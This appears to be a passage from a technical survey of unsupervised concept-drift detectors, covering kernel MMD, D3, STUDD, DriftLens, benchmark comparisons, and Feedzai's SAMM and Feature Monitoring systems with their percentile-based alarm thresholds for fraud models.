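$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

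Here x and x' are rows from the reference window, y and y' are rows from the target window, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. We can apply this to the table by placing day and night one kernel width apart, and doing the same for large and small payments. Two payments then have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group, 0.61 if they differ in one respect and 0.37 if they differ in both. The average is 0.659 within either month and 0.631 between the months, so MMD² is 0.056, and the kernel test detects the change that both one-column tests miss.

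This depends on the kernel's width. With a kernel ten times as wide, almost all payments look alike and MMD² falls to about 0.00001, which sampling noise would hide. Singh's explanation that a badly chosen kernel setting caused the missed shifts is therefore plausible.

A *permutation test* usually sets the alarm threshold. The program pools the two windows, splits the pool at random several hundred times, and raises an alarm if the MMD between the original windows is larger than, say, 95% of the values from the random splits. Comparing every row with every other is slow, since 100,000 rows make about 5 billion pairs. A common shortcut, *random Fourier features*, turns each row into a few hundred cosine values and compares the averages of these values in the two windows. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of rows.

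*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) introduced D3, a streaming version of the adversarial validation in Singh's experiment. D3 trains a classifier on part of a sliding window to tell old rows from new ones, then tests it on the rest. If the AUC is high enough, for instance above 0.7, D3 raises an alarm and discards the old rows.

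The classifier determines which changes D3 can find. D3 was proposed with linear classifiers, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the features. In the payment example, the distribution of this score is symmetric around the same midpoint in both months, whatever the weights, so the AUC stays at 0.5 and D3 raises no alarm. A decision tree could separate the months by splitting first on the hour and then on the amount.

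### Detectors that use a model

A shift in a feature that the deployed model barely uses can set off all of these detectors. STUDD, short for student-teacher drift detection, gives such features less influence by following the model's behaviour:

1. The deployed model, called the teacher, makes a prediction for each training case.
2. A second model, the student, learns to reproduce those predictions from the same inputs.
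3. In use, both models predict every new case, and the monitor records whether they disagree.
4. A change detector follows the rate of disagreement and raises an alarm when it shifts.

The student is expected to imitate the teacher well on familiar cases and less well on unfamiliar ones. For the last step, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses ADWIN, an adaptive-window method that keeps a window that grows while its average is stable. When the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part.

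Images, text and sound have no columns worth testing one by one, because a single pixel says little. DriftLens, which Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, designed for such data, uses the deployed network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which the network condenses each input before classifying it. In an offline phase, DriftLens summarises the embeddings of historical data by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It also sets its alarm thresholds from historical data. In use, it summarises each new window in the same way and computes the Fréchet distance between the two summaries:

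$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for reference and target, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the centre of the embeddings moves, and the second when their spread or correlation changes. DriftLens computes this distance for the whole window and for each predicted class separately, so an alarm also shows which classes have changed.

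Estimating a covariance matrix requires at least as many cases as the embedding has numbers. With 768 numbers per embedding and 20 classes, every window would need at least 15,360 cases, so DriftLens first shortens the embeddings with principal component analysis. Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens outperformed earlier detectors in 15 of 17 test cases, took at most 0.2 seconds per window and ran at least five times faster than the other detectors. They also report a correlation of at least 0.85 between its distance and the severity of the drift. A new version of the network needs a new baseline because its embeddings differ in scale and meaning.

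### Seven detectors on eleven streams

Designers usually test their own detectors on data they choose themselves. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, reimplemented other people's detectors and ran them on the same eleven real data streams. They began with 61 publications on unsupervised drift detection. They rejected 21 because the method needed labels and 15 because the description was too incomplete or informal to implement. Others proposed no detector or could not handle the data, which left ten algorithms. Two of these, NN-DVI and UCDD, ran too slowly to test. A third, EDFS, applies KS tests to random groups of features, and its results depended mostly on the random seed.

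The streams include electricity prices, weather records and photographs of the Rialto Bridge, but only one has sudden changes at known times with stable periods between them. It consists of 52,848 measurements of insects flying through a trap, with 33 features each. Changing the temperature in the trap changed how fast the insects beat their wings, and the stream contains five such changes. On this stream, Lukats and colleagues could compute the *Mean Time Ratio*:

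$$\mathrm{MTR} = \frac{\text{average time between false alarms}}{\text{average detection delay}} \times (1 - \text{share of changes missed})$$

The table gives each detector's best result, with time counted in insects.

| Detector | What it compares | Changes missed | Delay | Time between false alarms | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Old and new rows, with a classifier | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
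| BNDM | Each feature, with a Bayesian test | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | New rows with clusters fitted to old ones | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Old and new rows within each cluster | 0% | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
| OCDD | Share of new rows that look like outliers | 20% | 340 | 3,348 | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference between windows | 40% | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Average standard deviation of the features | 20% | 248 | 1,446 | 4.7 |

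D3 has by far the highest ratio, but it missed three of the five changes. Its average gap between false alarms is 20,664, so the stream has room for at most two gaps, and the ratio is based on only two or three false alarms. BNDM found all five changes and raised at most 11 false alarms. A hospital would probably prefer BNDM, and a team with no time to investigate alarms might prefer D3, but the ratio doesn't show this tradeoff. It is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would get no ratio.

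For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly. They attached each one to a classifier that learned from every case after predicting it, and reset the classifier at each alarm. Well-timed alarms should make the classifier more accurate. IBDD did best by this measure on five of the eleven streams, despite its poor ratio on the insects, because frequent resets help whether or not anything has changed, as long as the classifier still has enough data to learn from. In a stream of photographed objects, for example, guessing that each object belongs to the same class as the one before is right about 90% of the time, so a classifier trained on only the latest cases has an advantage. IBDD can trigger resets in quick succession because it needs no time to restart.

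A third measure, *lift-per-drift*, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, so it has the opposite bias and favors detectors that raise few alarms. One alarm that raises accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.04, while five alarms that raise it by 10 points in total score 0.02. D3 and SPLL each scored best on four streams. Lukats and colleagues recommend both as first choices when little is known about the drift. The evidence for SPLL is somewhat more balanced across measures, because it also missed only one of the five known changes.

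### How much depended on tuning

All these results are best cases, because Lukats and colleagues tried between 16 and 72 settings for most detectors and reported the best one for each stream and measure. A team can identify that setting only after the changes have happened. Many settings failed outright. UDetect raised no alarms in 45% of its runs, and OCDD raised alarms at fixed intervals in 38% of its runs. IBDD had no failures of either kind, and D3 had few.

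The best setting also depended on the measure. On the insect stream, D3 got its highest Mean Time Ratio by comparing 125 old rows with 125 new ones and requiring a classifier score of 0.8. It gave the most accurate classifier with 500 old rows, 50 new ones and a required score of 0.6. Window size was one of the most important settings, but none of the publications the team reviewed explains how to choose it.

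Cerqueira and colleagues propose a fairer way to tune detectors. They choose a detector's settings on all data sets except one and test it on the one left out, since a team would also have to choose settings before seeing the deployment data. This improved the median result over the default settings for most of the 14 detectors they tested, so some benefit of tuning carries over to unfamiliar data.

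### Joint tests at an online marketplace

Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, tested whole-row detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds its product recommendations. The table has no outcome column, so Pullu and colleagues made one. At first, they used a rule based on the similarity of product images, which labelled about 22% of rows "yes". From partway through the stream, they moved some rows towards a second rule, based on text similarity, which labels about 45% "yes", and left the inputs unchanged. They then cut the stream into 50 consecutive buckets and compared each with a fixed reference, using eleven columns that included the artificial label.

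The table gives averages over all eight scenarios. In the four strong ones, between 5% and 10% of all labels flipped, and in the four weak ones fewer than 0.6% did.

| Test | Alarms in changed buckets | Alarms in unchanged buckets | Seconds per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, column by column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| KS on random mixtures of columns | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| MMD, all pairs | 100% | 98% | 36 |
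| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48% | 10% | 5.5 |
| MMD, random Fourier features | 40% | 3% | 2.7 |

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over many random mixtures of columns. It detected 83% of the changed buckets in the strong scenarios. MMD with random Fourier features detected 80% of them, but none of those in the weak scenarios.

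The column-by-column KS test raised an alarm at every bucket because of two identifier columns, one for content (about 5.9 million distinct values) and one for its owner (about 183,000). The program compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the two sets of rows contained different identifiers. The KS distance on the identifier columns was about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed, while the real change produced a distance of about 0.06 on the label column. The test's result is the largest distance of any column, so it always came from the identifiers.

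Raising the alarm threshold above 0.20 would have stopped the false alarms but also hidden the real change. The standard formula gives a threshold of about 0.02 for eleven columns and samples of this size, so the label column could have set off the alarm by itself once the two identifiers were removed. Pullu and colleagues did not run the test without the identifiers, and they leave open whether the number of distinct values or the uneven sampling caused the false alarms. They suggest removing such columns or drawing both samples in the same way. Removing them seems right in either case, because a KS test relies on numerical order, which has no meaning for identifiers.

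Uneven sampling may also explain why the all-pairs MMD test failed. Pullu and colleagues suspect the kernel width, which varied slightly from bucket to bucket. A simpler possibility is that the test correctly detected differences between buckets. A permutation test checks whether two samples could come from the same population, and rows from different stretches of a live table often don't. The faster version of MMD avoided this problem because its threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances in 29 buckets from the same stream before the change. One unusual bucket, which Pullu and colleagues attribute to daytime traffic, largely determined that percentile. Its distance was about 20 times the average, which raised the threshold to about 15 times the average.

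In the marketplace experiment, the share of "yes" labels also rose, which a one-column test can detect, so the experiment does not show that joint tests detect changes in correlation. Better evidence comes from 20 synthetic streams in the same study, where the relationship between inputs and label changed while the inputs kept their distribution. In two of the five families, the column-by-column KS test detected no changes, even though the label was one of its columns, while the joint tests detected every change. The joint tests were probably responding to the link between inputs and label. This was possible only because they included the true labels, which a bank waiting for disputes does not have.

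### Do the windows create the drift?

The way the program picked its rows produced most of the measured distance in the identifier columns, which makes them an extreme case of the problem that Gower-Winter and colleagues describe in *The Window Dilemma*. They argue that a detector would ideally compare the distribution at an early moment with the distribution at a late one, but it has only a finite run of cases, which it must split at some point. The two parts represent the two moments well only if the split is in the right place, and finding that place requires knowing when the distribution changed, which is what the detector is meant to find out.

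Real streams rarely come with a record of when they changed, so nobody can check most alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that a model becoming more accurate after resetting at each alarm does not show the alarms were right, though researchers often point to such gains. The benchmark results for IBDD support this argument.

They then compared detectors with strategies that ignore drift, again on eleven real streams. Two of the streams give different results. The first four rows below are all for naive Bayes, a simple classifier.

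| Strategy | Accuracy, electricity prices | Accuracy, insects with abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Reset every 60 cases | 86.3% | 54.2% |
| Reset when IBDD raises an alarm | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Reset when D3 (with a tree) raises an alarm | 86.6% | 63.7% |
| Random forest, retrained regularly on recent cases | 81.9% | 69.8% |

On the electricity price data, resetting at fixed intervals worked as well as resetting on an alarm. On the insect data, where the temperature really did change abruptly, resetting on D3's alarms scored almost 10 percentage points higher than resetting every 60 cases, though a longer interval might have narrowed the gap. D3 also did better on the insect data with a tree than with a linear classifier, which reached only 58.6%.

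Gower-Winter and colleagues put more weight on the last row. Random forests retrained on a schedule beat most of the drift-aware methods across the eleven streams, and they ask why anyone needs a drift detector if keeping data and retraining works best. But a random forest is already a stronger classifier than naive Bayes, so the comparison is weak evidence about detection. The retraining also used true labels, which arrived after at most a few thousand cases and often after 50. A fraud team whose labels arrive weeks later cannot retrain on last night's payments, so it needs an alarm.

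Window length matters for cycles as well as for slow change. Lukats and colleagues built an artificial stream whose features rise and fall every 500 cases, with a lasting change every 5,000. Detectors that performed badly on it often had windows of 100 or 250 cases, which cover only part of a cycle, so the ordinary rise and fall can look like drift. A payment monitor has the same problem if it compares a Saturday with the Friday before. With suitable settings, BNDM found all 30 lasting changes in the artificial stream after an average of 94 cases, with at most one false alarm.

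Cerqueira and colleagues address the verification problem by creating the changes themselves. They shuffle a real data set to remove any existing drift, then alter the data from a random point onward, and repeat this 50 times. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set number of cases after the change. They compute precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of changes found, and combine the two into an F1 score. They also report the false-alarm rate and the delay as a fraction of the permitted time. Unlike the Mean Time Ratio, this method can score a detector that raises no false alarms. One weakness is that several alarms after the same change each count as correct, so repeated alarms raise a detector's precision.

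Only two of the 14 detectors, STUDD and ABCD(X), work without labels. ABCD(X) looks for changes in the inputs. The table gives average ranks for abrupt changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

| Change | STUDD | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Features trade places | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Cases above one feature's median disappear | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| One class becomes rarer | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| One class gets another's label | 9.6 | 13.1 |

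Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that label-free detectors do better when the features change than when the labels do. ABCD(X) fits that conclusion for only one of the two feature changes. It ranked near the bottom when half of one feature's range disappeared, although a plain KS test on that feature would give a distance of 0.5. A team that expects missing or cut-off data would benefit from running single-feature KS tests alongside any joint detector.

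The new measures do not resolve the disagreement about how to choose windows, because shuffling the data removes the daily and seasonal patterns that make the choice hard. A detector that does well on shuffled payments may still raise an alarm every Saturday when payments arrive in their original order. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling makes the test less realistic.

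## A percentile threshold in production: Feedzai's fraud monitor

A monitor can allow for ordinary fluctuations by basing its alarm threshold on the drift signal's past values. Feedzai's SAMM (Streaming system for Automatic Model Monitoring) raises an alarm when the signal exceeds the 95th percentile of its values so far. Pinto and colleagues designed it to catch sudden changes that develop over a few hours to a few days. After testing it on 22 million payments, they announced that Feedzai would include it in the next version of its fraud-detection product. Feedzai has since patented both the monitor and its threshold in the US.

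### The windows and the signal

SAMM monitors the fraud model's scores in two windows. The target window holds the latest payments, half an average day's worth, and the reference window holds the three average days' worth before them. In the smallest of the five test datasets, which averages 4,936 payments a day, the windows hold 2,468 and 14,808 payments. These counts are fixed, so the windows cover more time when payments are less frequent. Windows of fixed duration would hold fewer payments at night, which would make the signal noisier then.

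When a new payment enters the target window, the oldest payment in that window moves to the reference window, and the oldest payment in the reference window drops out. SAMM then recomputes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two windows' score histograms.

The target window covers only part of a day, so the signal can rise and fall daily if night-time payments tend to get different scores. Pinto and colleagues did not have this problem with their data, but they suggest building the reference window from the same hours on previous days to avoid it. *Adaptive Threshold Estimation for Streaming Data* (Sampaio, Pinto and colleagues, 2020), a patent application for the same system, gives the example of a coffee shop with a rush every morning. Comparing the rush with the hours before it could raise an alarm every day, while comparing it with earlier mornings would not.

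A fixed alarm threshold would not suit all five datasets, because the signal's noise depends on the number of payments. Under the chi-square law for windows without drift, the noise in the largest dataset, with 40,301 payments a day, is about an eighth of that in the smallest. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a fixed Jensen-Shannon cut-off of 0.1 on 22 features gave scattered alarms from sampling noise alone, and the alarms did not track the size of the real drift. A percentile computed from the signal's history adjusts to each dataset's noise and to daily cycles and other regular variation, which the chi-square law ignores.

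### SPEAR: a running percentile in little memory

An exact running percentile requires a record of every past signal value, over 9 million of them in the largest dataset. SAMM approximates it with the SPEAR algorithm (Streaming Percentiles EstimAtoR), which stores only n + 1 numbers, P₀ to Pₙ. These are the boundaries of n bins, placed so that each bin holds the same estimated number of past values. With 100 bins, P₉₅ is the estimate of the 95th percentile. With fewer bins, SPEAR may have to interpolate between two boundaries.

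The first n + 1 signal values, sorted by size, serve as the initial walls. SPEAR then handles each new value as follows:

1. It adds 1 to the count of the bin that contains the value. If the value lies beyond the outermost wall, that wall moves out to it.
2. It divides the new total count by n to get the target count per bin.
3. It goes through the bins from left to right. If a bin is below the target, its right wall moves right and takes over part of the next bin. If the bin is above the target, the wall moves left and the next bin gets the excess.

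SPEAR assumes that values are spread evenly within each bin, so a tenth of a bin's width holds a tenth of its count.

Suppose SPEAR has four bins and has processed 40 signal values, 10 per bin. The bin walls, in thousandths, are at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. A new value of 3 falls in the third bin, and the target count per bin rises to 41/4 = 10.25.

| Step | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Wall that moves |
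|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new value | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | none |
| Adjust bin 1 | 10.25 | 9.75 | 11 | 10 | P₁, from 1 to 1.025 |
| Adjust bin 2 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.5 | 10 | P₂, from 2 to 2.091 |
| Adjust bin 3 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.25 | P₃, from 4 to 3.955 |

Bin 1 is short by 0.25, and bin 2 has 10 values over a width of 1, so P₁ moves up by 0.25/10 = 0.025. Bin 2 is then short by 0.5. Bin 3 has 11 values over a width of 2, or 5.5 per unit, so P₂ moves up by 0.5/5.5 = 0.091. Bin 3 then has 0.25 too many, so P₃ moves down by 0.25/5.5 = 0.045. The estimates of the 25th percentile and the median rise and the estimate of the 75th percentile falls because the new value lies between P₂ and P₃.

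A pass from right to left gives the same P₂ and P₃ but a P₁ of 1.026. By the time this pass adjusts P₁, bin 2 has expanded into part of the sparser bin 3, and SPEAR treats the values in the enlarged bin as evenly spread. If every pass ran in the same direction, such differences could add up to a bias. Pinto and colleagues suggest averaging the results of the two passes for each value. It takes less computation to make one pass per value and either alternate the direction or choose it at random.

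Four bins are too few for a useful alarm threshold. Interpolation in the last bin puts the 95th percentile at 8.8, although three quarters of the values lie below 4. A single extreme value would push the estimate up further. With enough data, SPEAR's estimate stayed close to the exact running percentile on the one dataset for which Pinto and colleagues plot both. They leave a formal study of SPEAR's accuracy to later work.

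Each new value moves the walls less as the count grows. After 4 million values, a new value in the same place would move the median only about a hundred-thousandth as far as it did here. The alarm threshold therefore adapts very slowly late in a stream, which is a drawback after a release like the one in dataset B2.

### What the 95th percentile guarantees

Five percent of a series lies above its 95th percentile, so SAMM will be in alarm about 5% of the time as long as the signal's distribution stays the same, whether or not anything is wrong. In the smallest dataset, that is about 10.6 of the 212 days. If the signal keeps rising, SAMM will be in alarm more often, because new values keep exceeding the old ones.

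Frequent attacks cause the opposite problem. If attacks take up 10% of the time and always produce the highest signal values, the 95th percentile eventually settles at the median of those values, and about half of the attack time passes without an alarm. A percentile identifies the most unusual moments in a stream's history, but not whether they are unusual enough to matter. Raising alarms on the highest 5% of values may suit a team that can investigate only a limited number of them, but it is different from a 5% false-alarm rate, which applies only to periods without drift.

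The percentile also doesn't determine the number of alarms. Because successive windows overlap almost entirely, a signal that has crossed the threshold usually stays above it for a while. If a typical run above the threshold lasts half a day, the 10.6 days contain about 21 separate alarms, and if it lasts three days, they contain three or four. If the readings were independent, the signal would cross the threshold more than 200 times a day, at scattered moments.

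A run can also outlast the event that caused it. Suppose that for half a day, 10% of payments get scores in a range where no other payments fall. Once the target window covers exactly this half-day, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.036, ignoring noise. Half a day later, all of these payments are in the reference window, where they make up one payment in 60. The divergence is then about 0.006, and it stays there for two and a half days, even though the current payments are normal. In a dataset with little noise, a divergence of 0.006 could be enough to trigger an alarm.

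This second peak, which Sampaio and colleagues call an exit peak, is higher after a longer event because more of the reference window is abnormal. To avoid it, they propose freezing the reference window during an alarm that lasts longer than both windows combined, and moving only the target window until the alarm ends. They also describe reducing a run of alarms to two notifications, one when the signal crosses the threshold and one at its peak, where the unusual behaviour may be clearest.

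The same patent application includes an alternative to the fixed percentile, the *Tukey fence*:

$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of past signal values, and k is a number the team chooses. A peak adds thousands of high values to the signal's history because the values around it are high too. These values raise the 95th percentile much more than the quartiles. Suppose quiet values follow a bell curve, and very high values then grow to 10% of the history. The 95th percentile moves from 1.6 standard deviations above the quiet average into the range of the very high values. With k = 1, the fence rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations above that average.

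The fence doesn't fix the share of time the monitor spends in alarm, but its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the signal's distribution. With k = 1.5, 0.35% of values exceed the fence if they follow a normal distribution, and about 2% do if they follow the chi-square distribution for ten bins.

### The alarm report

Each alarm comes with a report to help an analyst find the cause. Like D3, SAMM trains a classifier to tell new payments from old ones, but it does so only after an alarm. The classifier uses the payments' features and fraud scores and consists of 50 decision trees, each at most five levels deep. It ranks the target payments by how strongly they differ from the reference payments, and the features by how much they help to separate the two windows. The report lists, for example, the top 10 features and the top 100 payments, and can include details such as card identifiers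 and email addresses.

The target window always comes after the reference window, so a feature that increases with time, such as a running transaction number, would separate the two perfectly without explaining anything. To remove such features, SAMM takes an early stretch of the stream and measures how strongly each feature depends on time. It then shuffles the feature's values about 60 times, measuring again each time. If the original result is higher than all the shuffled ones, SAMM excludes the feature from the reports. If a feature is unrelated to time, its original order is as likely as any shuffle to give the highest result, so the chance of wrongly excluding it is about 1 in 61. In the smallest dataset, which has 213 features, chance alone would exclude at most three or four on average.

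SAMM also checks the ranking of payments with a *validation curve*. It removes more and more of the top-ranked payments from the target window, recomputes the signal each time, and compares the results with those from removing random payments. If the top payments caused the alarm, removing them should lower the signal faster. Pinto and colleagues show one curve for an alarm and one for a "valley", a moment when the signal is close to zero. Removing the top payments did not lower the signal in the valley, but a signal close to zero can hardly fall, so a moment with an average signal would have been a better test.

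### How data scientists rated the reports

The five test datasets come from two companies. Dataset A covers three regions of an on-demand mobility company over 212 days, and dataset B covers two regions of an online merchant over 229 days. Each region has its own fraud model. Pinto and colleagues had no reliable record of past drift to compare with the alarms, so they consulted data scientists who worked with these data every day.

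They generated 20 reports per region and chose at random whether each would describe an alarm or a valley. This gave 52 alarms and 48 valleys. Each region had two data scientists, who received ten reports each and answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. How confident are you that this is a true alarm?
2. How clearly can you see a pattern in the payments?
3. How confident are you that this is a true alarm, now that you have seen the validation curve?

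The table gives the p-values from a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether alarms tended to get higher ratings than valleys.

| Question | Dataset A | Dataset B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True alarm? | 0.037 | 0.370 | 0.037 |
| 2. Clear pattern? | 0.037 | 0.822 | 0.220 |
| 3. True alarm, with the curve? | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.000056 |

The overall result for the first question was significant, but the p-value does not measure the size of the difference. Working backwards from the p-value suggests that a random alarm got a higher rating than a random valley about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest difference, given that the valleys were the calmest moments in the stream.

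For the third question, the figure is about 72%. But the validation curve starts at the current value of the signal, which is high for an alarm and close to zero for a valley. A data scientist could therefore tell alarms from valleys by the height of the curve, without judging whether the payments were suspicious. The answers to the first question are better evidence that the alarms were useful.

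The second question gave no significant result overall. Some data scientists later said they hadn't had time to study the reports closely, which may explain why they saw no pattern even in alarms they believed in. Apparently only one person rated each report, so the study can't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

Results were worse for dataset B on all three questions. Pinto and colleagues had lowered its alarm threshold to the 85th percentile because they had heard that these data contained more anomalies. On a stable signal, this triples the time in alarm from 5% to 15%, or from 11 to 34 of the 229 days. The extra alarms are by definition less extreme, and Pinto and colleagues suspect that many were false, particularly before the release in B2. They did not look for attacks that SAMM had missed.

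### Feature Monitoring, the 2022 redesign

*Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (Conde, Moreira et al., 2022) describes a later Feedzai monitor that differs from SAMM in almost every part.

| | SAMM | Feature Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it follows | Model scores | Every input feature |
| Reference | The previous three days | A fixed period, such as the model's training period |
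| Recent data | The last half-day's worth of payments | A histogram in which older payments gradually lose weight |
| Alarm threshold | 95th percentile of all past signal values | A p-value of 0.01 for all features together |
| Checks | At every payment | Once a day in the experiments |

Feature Monitoring keeps a histogram for each feature instead of storing recent payments. When a payment arrives, it multiplies all the counts by a number slightly below 1 and then adds 1 to the bin for the payment's value. The *half-life*, the time it takes for a payment's weight to fall by half, takes the place of a window length. Conde and colleagues tried half-lives of one week, two weeks and one month.

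The threshold comes from the reference period alone. The program picks many random moments in that period and measures how far the moving histogram at each moment was from the histogram of the whole period. In use, a feature's p-value is the share of these distances that are larger than the current distance. The monitor therefore doesn't have to be in alarm for a set share of the time, and later attacks can't raise the threshold.

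The method also tolerates fluctuations that were normal in the reference period, unlike an ordinary significance test. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none had any practical meaning. If the reference is fixed, a permanent change keeps the alarm on. Sampaio, Silva and colleagues suggest in *Automated Feature Monitoring For Data Streams* (2022) that an administrator replace the reference data with recent data in such cases.

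The program corrects for the number of features, N, by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying the i-th by N + 1 − i. It raises an alarm if any product is below 0.01. Conde and colleagues call this the Holm-Bonferroni correction, but Holm's procedure stops at the first product that is too large. If 100 features all had a p-value of 0.005, the first product would be 0.5, and Holm's procedure would raise no alarm. The rule as Conde and colleagues state it would raise one, because the last product would be 0.005. Holm's procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% regardless of how the features depend on one another, but the rule as stated does not always do so.

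Overlapping data are a bigger problem. With 100 features, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0001, and Conde and colleagues calculate that estimating a p-value that small takes about 92,000 random moments. Their calculation treats the moments as independent, but neighbouring moments have nearly the same histogram, as in SAMM. One of their datasets, from an online merchant, has a reference period of six weeks and 615 features, so its smallest p-value has to be below 0.01/615, which corresponds to about one minute in six weeks. In practice, a feature's distance therefore has to exceed the highest value it reached during the reference period to raise an alarm.

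If all weeks were independent and alike, each feature would have a one-in-seven chance of reaching a new high in the seventh week, so almost 90 of the 615 features would do so without any drift. For another merchant, with a ten-month reference period and 183 features, about four features a week would reach a new high. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the actual false-alarm rate is well above 1%, especially when the reference period is short.

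Conde and colleagues ran 27 configurations on each of four card-payment datasets and counted alarms on consecutive days as one. A longer half-life led to fewer separate alarms, because brief changes had less effect on the histogram. The choice of distance mattered more than it had for SAMM. On numerical features, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave the most alarms and the Jensen-Shannon divergence the fewest. The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the bins, so a payment that moves to a distant bin counts no more than one that moves to an adjacent bin.

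The best evidence for the redesign comes from two real incidents at the merchant with the ten-month reference period. In the first, the number of card registrations spiked. The monitor did not track that number, but related features set off an alarm, and the team responsible for the merchant learned of the spike only when Conde and colleagues asked about it. In the second, more and more payments lacked a billing ZIP code. The monitor detected this within days, while the team had taken months to notice. SAMM might have missed both incidents if the fraud scores had barely changed.

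In a third test, on public data, Conde and colleagues converted 10% of payment amounts from dollars to cents for one month. The p-values of the amount and of derived features, such as a card's average payment, began to fall immediately and recovered after the month ended. The monitor reacted more slowly with a half-life of one month than with a half-life of one week.

Feedzai also reports that a large European bank used Feedzai's Feature Investigation product, which compares features with the training period, and found missing values and new customer behaviour within a day. The bank then repaired its data feed and retrained the model. This is a vendor's account of a success, and Conde and colleagues likewise chose incidents they could confirm. Neither source reports what share of alarms were false.

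## What a new model release does to the alarm threshold

SAMM's alarm threshold depends on every signal value since monitoring began, so it suits the current signal only if past values resemble present ones. A new release can suddenly change the signal because the new model may score the same payments differently, while the monitor's windows and percentile are still based partly on data from the old model.

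### The release in dataset B2

B2, one of the datasets Pinto and colleagues used, comes from the busier of the online merchant's two regions and includes a model release. When the new fraud model went live, the signal peaked above 0.01 bits, on a scale where the Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of 1, and then settled at a different level from before. B2's windows are so large that, with ten score bins, sampling noise would produce an average signal only about a hundredth of this peak. A credit analyst would still read the peak as "little change", because 0.01 bits is about 0.007 in natural-log units, equivalent to a PSI of roughly 0.055.

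The signal was lower after the release. Pinto and colleagues had set this merchant's threshold at the 85th percentile, which was roughly the 95th percentile of the post-release values. The signal was therefore above the threshold about 15% of the time before the release and about 5% afterwards. If the signal values follow an exponential distribution in both periods, with many small values and few large ones, the average signal fell by a little over a third. Under the same assumption, if the threshold had been set at the 95th percentile, as SAMM did on the other company's data, the signal would have exceeded it about 1% of the time after the release.

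The lower threshold kept the monitor sensitive after the release but also produced more alarms before it. Pinto and colleagues suspect that many of those earlier alarms were false, but they have no direct evidence because the data scientists' ratings for dataset B combine both regions and both periods. A single release also cannot show whether the new model made the signal quieter or the merchant's traffic happened to become steadier at the same time.

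A release can cause three separate problems for a monitor like SAMM:

- *Stale reference*: the reference window still holds the old model's scores, so the signal spikes.
- *Stale threshold*: the percentile still reflects the old signal's fluctuations.
- *Contamination*: the spike itself enters the percentile and raises it.

### Stale reference: a spike of three and a half days

With sliding windows, the spike ends without anyone's help. Half a day after the release, the target window holds only new scores and the reference window only old ones, so the signal peaks. Over the next three days, new scores replace the old ones in the reference window. For modest shifts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of the difference between the histograms. Ignoring noise, this gives the following course:

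| Days since the release | New scores in target window | New scores in reference window | Signal, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 17% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 3% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In B2, the two windows together hold about 141,000 payments, so the spike lasts until that many have arrived. Until then, it can hide other events. If fraudsters attack the day after the release, the signal is already above the threshold, so the attack triggers no new alarm.

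If the reference window is fixed, the signal never returns to its earlier level. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes the same outcome in fault detectors for complex systems, which can keep raising false alarms after a regime change because they classify normal behavior in the new regime as a fault.

### Stale threshold: months of wrong alarm rates

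Once the windows have refilled, the signal again compares like with like, but the alarm threshold still depends on the old signal. Let F₁ and F₂ be the cumulative distributions of the signal before and after the release, and let w be the share of post-release values among all values so far. Leaving the spike aside, the running 95th percentile is the value t that solves

$$(1-w)\,[1-F_1(t)] + w\,[1-F_2(t)] = 0.05$$

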